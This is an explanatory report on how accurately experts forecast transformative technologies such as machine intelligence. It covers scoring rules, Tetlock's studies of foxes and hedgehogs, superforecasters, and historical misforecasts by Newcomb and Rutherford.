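# Expert Forecasts of Transformative Technology, and Whether Experts' Own Theories Mislead Them

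## What would show that a theory misled an expert?

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science have forecast when machines would match human intelligence and by what method. These forecasts matter outside the field because machine intelligence may be a transformative technology, meaning one that changes society about as much as farming or industry did. Many of the older forecasts failed. Some gave dates that were decades too early, and others ruled out methods that later worked. A popular explanation is that experts become attached to an intellectually satisfying theory, defend it past the point where the evidence supports it, and base their forecasts on it. A stronger version adds that the failed theories were the ones that had moved away from biology.

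Both versions are easier to assert than to check. An expert who was wrong may have been unlucky, or may have known no more than anyone else did at the time. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary and a way of scoring forecasts.

### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field a forecast is about. A published AI researcher, for example, is a domain expert on questions about AI but not on how fast factories will reorganise around a new machine.

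Elite opinion means the views of highly credentialed and widely trusted people, whether or not they work in the field. *Common sense as a prior* recommends starting from such opinion and identifies these people by indicators that many others would accept, such as business or academic success. As a rough guide, it suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. Elites often defer to domain experts, but not equally in every field. According to the essay, they will probably follow physicists on physics, give economists partial weight and give philosophers less. Evidence that the elites of some decade were wrong about computers therefore doesn't establish whether computer scientists were wrong too.

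Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, where most questions concerned short-range geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament that brought them together with domain experts, and treats the two groups as having different claims to knowledge. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find no empirical basis for weighting the two groups' forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at human level or above. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and staff checked it.

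Forecasts also differ in what they predict. A date forecast predicts when a capability will arrive, a route forecast predicts which approach will or will not lead to machine intelligence, and an impact forecast predicts the later effects on work, growth or security. A person can be right on one and wrong on another. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in ordinary products, and both from measurable change in society. They point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. A route forecast does not determine a date forecast either. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that language models of the current kind cannot reach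 human-level intelligence, yet in 2024 he estimated that human-level AI was several years, if not a decade, away, with a long tail of later dates.

Route forecasts are the hardest to score. Someone who says that a method will never produce machine intelligence cannot be proved wrong until it does, and someone who says that it will succeed can always say it needs more time. In practice, a critic has to look for smaller claims made alongside the main forecast, such as that a certain kind of system will not translate a text or win a contest by a given year.

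### Symbols, networks and scale

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic. A programmer writes down that every bird has wings and that a robin is a bird, and a general inference procedure derives that a robin has wings. Anyone can read the steps afterwards. If intelligence works like this, progress comes from writing down more knowledge and searching its consequences faster, and a system without explicit rules should fail wherever exact structure matters, as in grammar or proof.

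Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network learns from examples rather than from rules written by people. A training procedure gives it an example, compares its output with the right answer, adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Information about birds, for example, ends up spread across the connection strengths, where a person cannot easily find it. Deep learning, the present-day form of connectionism, uses many layers of units. The units resemble nerve cells only loosely. Most early AI researchers preferred symbols to connectionist networks.

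Scaling means improving a learning system by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable connection strengths). Its appeal comes from measurements showing that a network's error on its training task falls roughly as C^(−b), where C is the computing power used in training and b is a small constant. Every doubling of C therefore cuts the error by the same fraction, which would be about 3.4% if b were 0.05. Sarma and colleagues report that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Experts disagree about whether the curve will continue and whether it leads to general intelligence at all, and even those who fully accept neural networks can doubt that making them larger is enough.

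### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Calibration is useful but easy to achieve. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

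The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster tells occasions when an event will happen from those when it won't. It is the mean of (p − x)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squares for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double those given here. On the 0-to-1 scale, the ten rain forecasts in his example score about 0.095, whereas forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

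Brier wanted a score that a forecaster could not improve by misstating his beliefs. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, his expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so he should expect a worse score if he states more or less confidence than he has.

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 25% scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave similar probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%.

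A single miss of this kind proves little. If one of ten such events happens, the forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 on each of the nine that do not, and the one who said 25% scores 0.06. Averaged over all ten, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.11, so the first did better overall despite scoring worse on the event that happened. The second does better only if more than 17.5% of such events happen, and nobody can estimate that rate from one case.

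Four cases are not much better evidence than one when all four depend on how fast one technology advances, because anyone who misjudged the speed misjudged all four. Over the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes, which also covered energy and weapons, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups almost equally accurate, with no statistically significant difference. However, a single occurrence is enough to refute a forecast that something will never happen, and strong theories tend to produce such forecasts.

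### Five tests for the charge

A pet theory is one to which an expert is more committed than the evidence warrants. The classic description is in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture by the geologist Chamberlin that *Science* printed in 1890. He compared the attachment to a parent's love. In his account, a premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted one, then a ruling one. Along the way, its author unconsciously picks out and magnifies the facts that fit, neglects those that do not, and holds the theory in a way that is "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative". His remedy was to consider several hypotheses at once. He thought old river valleys, ice and a sagging crust had all helped form the basins of the Great Lakes, and that a geologist who considered only one of these would stop looking too soon.

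Chamberlin relied on observations of himself and his colleagues and gave no measurements. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later measured experts' accuracy and found that those he called hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea, were less accurate than those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas. Chamberlin also conceded that a ruling theory may happen to be true, so an expert's devotion to a theory does not by itself show that it misled them. The five tests below are original to this report and are not an established method.

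1. The forecast followed from the theory. An expert's guess on an unrelated matter does not count.
2. The forecast was wrong, on a reading that its author would have accepted when making it.
3. It erred in the direction the theory implied. A theory on which networks are weak should lead its holder to expect too little of them.
4. People without the theory did better on the same question, with the same evidence open to them.
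5. The holder did not revise once the results were in.

In an invented case, a logician believes that proof needs explicit rules that current AI lacks, and declares in 2022 that no AI system will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The forecast came from the theory and underestimated AI progress. But in the real 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave that result a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The logician's flat denial gets a Brier score of 1, where 0 is perfect, and those probabilities get about 0.95 and 0.84. The superforecasters were generalists with no theory of proof to defend, and they missed almost as badly, so the theory probably added little to an error that nearly everyone made.

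Even if outsiders had predicted much better, the charge that a pet theory misled the logician would still depend on what the logician did next. If the logician dropped the theory in August 2025, it was misleading, but it was an ordinary hypothesis that turned out false rather than a pet theory. Sarma and colleagues count revision as a healthy sign. One of their examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who late in 2025 moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Refusal to revise is harder to interpret, because the evidence can go against a true theory for a decade.

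For old controversies, the comparison with outsiders is the weak point, because few people recorded probabilities and those who turned out right were often just as attached to a rival theory. When two camps make opposite forecasts, one will be right, but its success does not show that it weighed the evidence more fairly. Where measurements exist, trend extrapolation, which means continuing a measured curve without a theory of its cause, is a better basis for comparison.

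### Traps in judging old forecasts

Readers today know how the contest between symbols and networks has gone so far, and that knowledge may distort their judgment of the people who bet on symbols. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported that people who learn an outcome rate it as having been more likely than they otherwise would, and largely fail to notice the effect. Fischhoff and Beyth called this tendency "creeping determinism". Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, recounts a related study in which Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to rate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their ratings. People who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely.

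The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, from 2021, and two failures, one of them from 2025. Even so, researchers can guard against the bias with little effort by using written, dated forecasts and judging them against what was known at that date.

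A critic who collects only memorable failures will find experts foolish in whatever way he was looking for. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the actual figure as $7.50. A critic could therefore quote the AI questions to argue that forecasters are too timid about technology, or the energy questions to argue the opposite. People who believe that pet theories mislead experts can make a pet theory of that belief too, and select the facts that fit it.

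When a forecast is vague, both sides can claim it proved them right. Sarma and colleagues note that most historical predictions about AI were informal and had vague targets. Even careful wording leaves much room for interpretation. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, it was 2116.

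People sometimes dispute what an outcome means even when the forecast's wording is clear. In 2023 the language model GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers then found the model could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had been trained on the questions. A sceptic who had forecast that no such system would soon have expert knowledge could therefore disagree with an opponent about whether the forecast was right. Tournament organisers sometimes settle such disputes in advance by naming a judge. One question from 2022 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists; superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Naming a judge makes the question answerable, but it also makes the forecast partly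 about what Bostrom will say.

Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimism draws money and talent into a field. Pessimism may keep them away. If a pessimistic forecast discourages funders from backing an approach, it can look correct for years simply because hardly anyone tried that approach.

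## How accurate are experts in general, and which do worst?

Most of the evidence from scoring experts' forecasts against outcomes comes from politics and economics. Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts in those fields and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts state probabilities, compared these with forecasts from outsiders and statistical rules, and recorded what the experts said after the outcomes were known.

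### Tetlock's twenty-year study

Tetlock recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field, according to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

For each question, an expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes. A country's economy, for instance, might grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. An expert who expected a government to hold its position at the next election might put six points on that, three on it losing ground and one on it gaining, which amounts to probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. David Epstein's essay on the study, reprinted by A Medley of Potpourri as *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), puts the number of such probabilities at 82,361. At three per question, that makes about 27,450 forecasts, though *Forecasting Tournaments*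 (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives about 29,000.

Each question had three possible outcomes, so a forecaster who knew nothing could give each one a probability of one third. Tetlock called this baseline forecaster the chimp. He scored everyone on calibration and on discrimination, which measures how far they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. The scores below come from Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*. Higher is better, and the average expert is at zero.

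| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Chimp (a third on each outcome) | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, narrow version | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates, broad version | −0.045 |

The experts barely did better than chance. They did worse than simple rules that predicted each case would continue its recent course, and much worse than autoregressive models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. These models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. However, simple rules that set each outcome's probability to its recent frequency did worse than chance.

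Tetlock found little difference in accuracy between specialists and people he called dilettantes. This is often summarised as experts doing no better than ordinary newspaper readers, including by Kahneman and Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but that is probably a misreading. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb reviewed the evidence on experts and skilled amateurs in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), and Leech later went back to Tetlock's book. He found that the dilettantes were themselves experts, answering questions outside their own area, and that Tetlock explains this only in the last appendix. The real novices, Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than the experts. General knowledge of politics therefore seems to have helped a good deal, but specialising within politics seems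 to have added hardly anything.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the comparison with the chimp is unfair to experts. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so nobody could lose points for an absurd prediction. On easier questions, Caplan argues, experts would have done much better than guessing. Collins accepts this but thinks experts should be judged against extrapolation, and they do worse than that. The study also gave experts little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, there were no public winners or losers, and the experts probably gave many answers without much thought.

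### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock then looked for what separated the better experts from the worse. Education, years of experience, access to classified information, and being on the left or the right made no detectable difference. Famous experts did slightly worse than obscure ones. Style of reasoning had the strongest relationship with accuracy.

He measured thinking style with questions that drew on the need for closure, psychologists' term for a preference for firm answers over ambiguity. The answers placed each expert on a continuum from hedgehog to fox. Hedgehogs, who could be Marxists or libertarians, confidently apply their one idea to many subjects, while foxes distrust grand ideas and more readily see the case for the opposite outcome.

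Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, so the average hedgehog would have done better by assigning every outcome a probability of one third. This gap is about as large as the one between the average expert and cautious extrapolation. Tetlock found the distinction by searching through many traits, so some of the gap could be luck, but the result was significant at the 1% level. It also has some support from later work, in which Tetlock and colleagues report that actively open-minded thinking, a related trait, helped predict accuracy in a new group of forecasters.

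Foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse inside theirs. Tetlock said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs do worse there because they use what they know selectively, to justify extreme predictions. For example, a specialist in a country's politics who has one theory of why regimes fall knows enough about the country to find many facts that fit. Outside their field, hedgehogs have fewer facts to support their theories, so their predictions are less extreme.

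Long-range questions make this worse. A theory that pressure is building in a country implies little about next month, but seems to imply a collapse within five years. In his review of the book, LeCompte says hedgehogs project their theories rigidly and predict too much change. Under Brier's scoring rule, if a regime has a 30% chance of falling, a forecaster who says 90% worsens his expected score by (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 compared with saying 30%, while one who says 40% worsens it by only 0.01.

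This is close to what Chamberlin described in 1890, but now there are measurements. It also bears on whether a theory can do harm that ignorance does not, since the same hedgehogs did better on subjects they knew less about. The evidence is correlational, however. A liking for firm answers may lead people both to choose grand theories and to state extreme probabilities, so the theories may be only part of the cause of their errors.

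When Tetlock averaged the hedgehogs' forecasts, the average was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. Hedgehogs with opposite theories made opposite mistakes, which cancelled out. In a profession where nearly everyone holds the same theory, mistakes would not cancel this way.

The foxes' openness could also make them less accurate. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities to a set of detailed scenarios covering the same possibilities. The probabilities should have summed to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible once described. Even after the foxes adjusted their figures to sum to 1, their accuracy had fallen to the hedgehogs' level.

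### After a miss

Tetlock also measured how far experts revised their views when a forecast failed. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of his view of a country. He thinks an election has an 80% chance of taking place if he is right and a 20% chance if a rival is right. If the election doesn't take place, that outcome was four times as likely under the rival's view, which cancels the expert's 4-to-1 odds, so by Bayes' rule his confidence should drop to 50%. Collins reports that surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%. In this example, the fox would end up at about 62% and the hedgehog at about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became surer of their view after its forecast failed.

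Experts whose predictions failed kept giving the same defences. In the close-call defence, they argued that their analysis was sound because the predicted event almost happened, as when a coup failed by an hour. In the off-on-timing defence, they said the event would still happen, only later. Others said they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overestimate a threat than to miss it. Tetlock (2005, ch. 1, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*) heard the same defences from supporters of the invasion of Iraq after nobody found the weapons they had predicted. Some asked for patience, some suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been prudent given what people knew at the time.

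Any of these defenses can be valid in a given case, but people's one-sided use of them shows bias. According to Collins, experts often asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none offered it to a rival who had predicted something that nearly occurred. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defenses, the hedgehogs still trailed. The claim that time would prove them right could hold for at most a few hedgehogs, because they held incompatible views about where history was going. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, though foxes did this less.

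Forecasters of machine intelligence who use the timing defence concede that their date was wrong but maintain that they were right about how it would be achieved. This is fair if they put little weight on the date.

The economist John Cochrane offers a better defence in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011). He argues that nobody can do well on unconditional questions, such as how fast an economy will grow, but that theorists with one strong tool do best on conditional ones, such as how much it will grow if the government passes a large stimulus. Tetlock's questions were unconditional, so they cannot settle this. Route forecasts in AI are often conditional too, since they predict what will happen if researchers keep enlarging a certain kind of network. They can be scored once somebody does so.

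### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study recorded how experts forecast when nobody pushed them, while his second looked for the best forecasting people could manage. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five research teams. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. IARPA picked questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, and ranked the teams by Brier score.

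The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group by 60%. Members of the control group worked alone and without training. The project's volunteers were amateurs, but the 743 studied in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

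The project randomly assigned people to different working conditions so it could estimate how much each contributed. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added 35%. One such method pushes the average forecast away from 50% by converting it to odds, raising the odds to a power greater than one, and converting the result back to a probability. With a power of 2, an average of 70% has odds of 2.33 to 1, which become 5.44 to 1, or about 84%. This helps because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is rightly cautious, while the group knows more than any member.

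Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams of superforecasters. They didn't slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if their success had been luck. In the second year, their combined forecasts beat the target IARPA had set for the fourth.

### Do superforecasters beat specialists?

Superforecasters became famous for beating intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. A newspaper column based on a leak made the figure public in 2013. Leech and Yagudin traced the usual justification for it to an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, in which the project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23.

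That comparison confounds the forecasters' skill with the method used to combine their forecasts. The project weighted its forecasters by their past accuracy and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the probability, and such markets tend to do worse than well-combined polls when few people trade. A follow-up, *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, Institute for Progress, 2023), puts the gap in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the amateurs' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' forecasts.

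The paper may not have tested either of the groups in the headline. Readers of the Arb review pointed out that the winning method pooled thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Nobody outside the agencies knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own specialties, and a specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, is not a domain expert on the price of the rouble.

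Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, on 217 questions about infectious disease. The forecasters were about 3% better, and experts who were also practised forecasters did best. The 3% difference is hard to interpret because the experts had volunteered to forecast and may have been better at it than their colleagues. Evidence from single events is mixed. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus beat a panel of experts on American COVID-19 cases and deaths, but days before the battle of Kyiv in 2022 they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city, even though US intelligence had been warning of an invasion for weeks.

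They are 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that these forecasters beat simple models, but they found too little evidence to say the same about experts. They lean slightly towards specialists on machine learning, arguing that a person has to understand how these systems work to predict how they will improve as they grow. However, they put only a 40% probability on expertise helping substantially there.

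### When experience produces skill

Some experts are very good. Shanteau (1992) argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied experts in different fields. Those who studied judgments of human behaviour, as in clinical psychology, found poor performance, while those who studied stable subjects such as physics found skill. He listed astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and insurance analysts among the good performers, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor ones.

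Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something stored in memory. This works only if the environment contains cues that reliably go with outcomes and the person gets enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A nurse in a neonatal unit sees many infants and soon finds out which of them were developing an infection. A stockbroker also gets plenty of feedback but can learn little from it, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future changes.

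Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them. Skill in one part of a job also doesn't carry over to the rest. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors judge accounts receivable better than signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical of professionals, who often can't tell where their skill ends.

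Autoregressive models explained nearly half the variation in the outcomes that Tetlock's experts found so hard to predict, so there were regularities to learn. The experts had not learned them, or had talked themselves out of using them. It therefore seems too strong to read Tetlock's results as showing that long-range political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex.

Forecasting a technology decades ahead meets these conditions poorly. A researcher who makes a twenty-year forecast at 30 can't check it until 50, and one who makes it at 50 may have retired before he can. A weather forecaster gets more feedback than that in a week. The cases also don't repeat, so researchers can't learn the signs of machine intelligence from earlier arrivals. A forecast that scares off funders can also make itself come true, much as the physician's did.

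The regularities that exist are mostly in measured trends, such as the growth of computing power, and a statistical rule can follow these at least as well as a person can. AI researchers get fast feedback on their daily work, because an experiment can produce results within hours. Kahneman and Klein's account implies that they should have good intuitions about whether a change to a network will help, but much weaker ones about what networks will be doing in twenty years. They may feel equally sure of both judgments.

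### Are scientists different?

A scientist could fairly object that Tetlock studied pundits, so his findings may not apply to scientists. Physicists and mathematicians are on Shanteau's list of good performers, and politics is full of partisans with no reason to admit a mistake. Leech and Yagudin concede that in a field like research mathematics, most outsiders wouldn't understand the question, let alone answer it well. Tetlock himself wrote that scientists value the tenacity needed to reduce superficial complexity to something simple. Much the same quality made his hedgehogs inaccurate, but physicists need it to avoid abandoning a good theory at the first awkward result.

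But Shanteau's physicists were rated well for their work in physics, where the objects of study are stable. The date a field reaches a goal depends on funding, prices, rivals and future discoveries. In those respects, forecasting it is more like answering Tetlock's questions about economies than solving a problem in mechanics.

Scientific training doesn't prevent scientists from making mistakes in their own subject either. In 1969 Tversky and Kahneman asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments would need. The respondents relied on intuition and broke statistical rules they certainly knew. Earlier, in 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl had reviewed about twenty comparisons between predictions by simple formulas and by trained clinicians. The formulas did better in almost every one, though they used only part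 of the information the clinicians had.

The Good Judgment Project provides a small example of scientists predicting a scientific result. Before it had data on its elite teams, it informally asked experts whether the teams would work. Some predicted no benefit because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Others predicted a large benefit because past performance and intelligence predict future performance. Both principles are sound, but neither can be used to determine how much of the forecasters' early success was luck. The first group was wrong because it misjudged that amount.

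## How well have experts forecast other technologies?

Scientists' best-known mistakes about technology are claims that something could not be done. Most collections of these mistakes include the astronomer Simon Newcomb on flying machines and the physicist Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy. Both men said roughly what people quote, but their original wording makes both cases less clear-cut.

### Newcomb, Rutherford and Clarke's rule

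In *Is the Airship Coming?*, one of his essays on flight, Newcomb argued that the answer depended on scientific discoveries nobody had yet made. Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) dates the essay to September 1901 and reprints its prediction that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

He gave his main argument in *The Independent*, a weekly magazine, on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. According to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, it rested on the law of nature that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length. Doubling every dimension of a working model makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight.

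The sentence that critics usually quote comes from his later book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. Today in Science History, a collection of quotations, reproduces it with a misprint and a few words missing, and *The Impossible Flying Machine* has a fuller text. In both versions, Newcomb considers it as good as proven that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" will make a practical flying machine. But in the 1903 article he thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover forces able to carry them between continents faster than a bird.

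Newcomb allowed that people might fly but ruled out doing it by known means, so his claim was a route forecast. The Wrights then flew using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can stay up by flying faster. His theory seems to have misled him, but he was an astronomer, so his forecast counts here as elite opinion rather than domain expertise.

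Rutherford, a domain expert, gave his talk at the 1933 British Association meeting on 11 September, according to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (F., 1933). The physics blog Backreaction (2011) quotes *Nature*'s 16 September issue as calling hopes of power from transmuting atoms "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a press cable in the Ashburton Guardian, also has the word "moonshine", but in a different sentence. Rutherford almost certainly used the word, since it appears in both reports, but both are paraphrases, so his exact wording is uncertain.

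Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator. Backreaction compares getting energy this way to making antimatter fuel in a particle accelerator, and calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context. Nuclear power came instead from neutrons splitting uranium, which nobody knew about until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. Rutherford was right if he meant only the proton beam, but wrong within ten years if he meant atomic energy in general.

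The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a general rule from such cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. Newcomb was 68 in 1903, and Rutherford was 62 in 1933. Clarke counted physicists over thirty as elderly, so his rule was not limited to scientists in their sixties.

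"Very probably wrong" is a claim about a rate, which can't be calculated from a list of mistakes alone. Twenty famous dismissals that proved false would mean scientists were wrong half the time if they had made forty such statements, but 1% of the time if they had made two thousand. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected, which includes automobiles and flying machines, but also levitation, telepathy and communication with the dead. Scientists who called those last three impossible have been right so far, but a list of mistakes leaves out their statements.

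Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to rely on its own forecasts, so Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Most of the arguments he had seen were anecdotal, with believers in long-range forecasting listing old predictions that look prescient and sceptics listing ones that failed badly.

### Scoring whole collections of forecasts

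A better method is to check every forecast in a source. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, based on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely.

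This is a poor result for events that Kahn and Wiener had called very likely. If "very likely" meant 85%, and 45 of the hundred happened, their Brier score would be about 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They expected too much of technology, which is the opposite of Newcomb's mistake.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright thinks this is because computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. However, he divided the hundred forecasts among nine fields, an average of about eleven each, so the 80% may be based on only a few forecasts.

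Futurists who grade their own forecasts report higher accuracy. The futurist Andy Hines writes on his blog, Andy Hinesight, that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78% of the time and wrong only 3%. Hines found Albright's much lower figure sobering.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) looked for what accurate forecasts had in common. They counted a forecast as a success if the predicted event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the year it named. A ten-year forecast made in 2000, for example, succeeded if the event occurred between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though the longer forecasts had a wider window.

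Only two of the nine attributes examined, the time horizon and the forecasting method, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces this research to a 2012 report for the US Defense Department, and says methods based on measured trends predicted timing better than methods based on opinion. This fits Tetlock's finding that experts did worse than simple extrapolation.

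Events arrived later than forecast about as often as they arrived earlier. This is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate technology, at least among people who name a date. It doesn't test Clarke's rule, because someone who thinks a technology is impossible gives no date and so wouldn't be in the sample.

A later study rated distant forecasts much more favourably. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, nearly all made in the 1990s. Their five sources included a think-tank report, an army project and a novel by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists, all with doctorates, scored each forecast they felt qualified to judge from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. The average score was 0.76.

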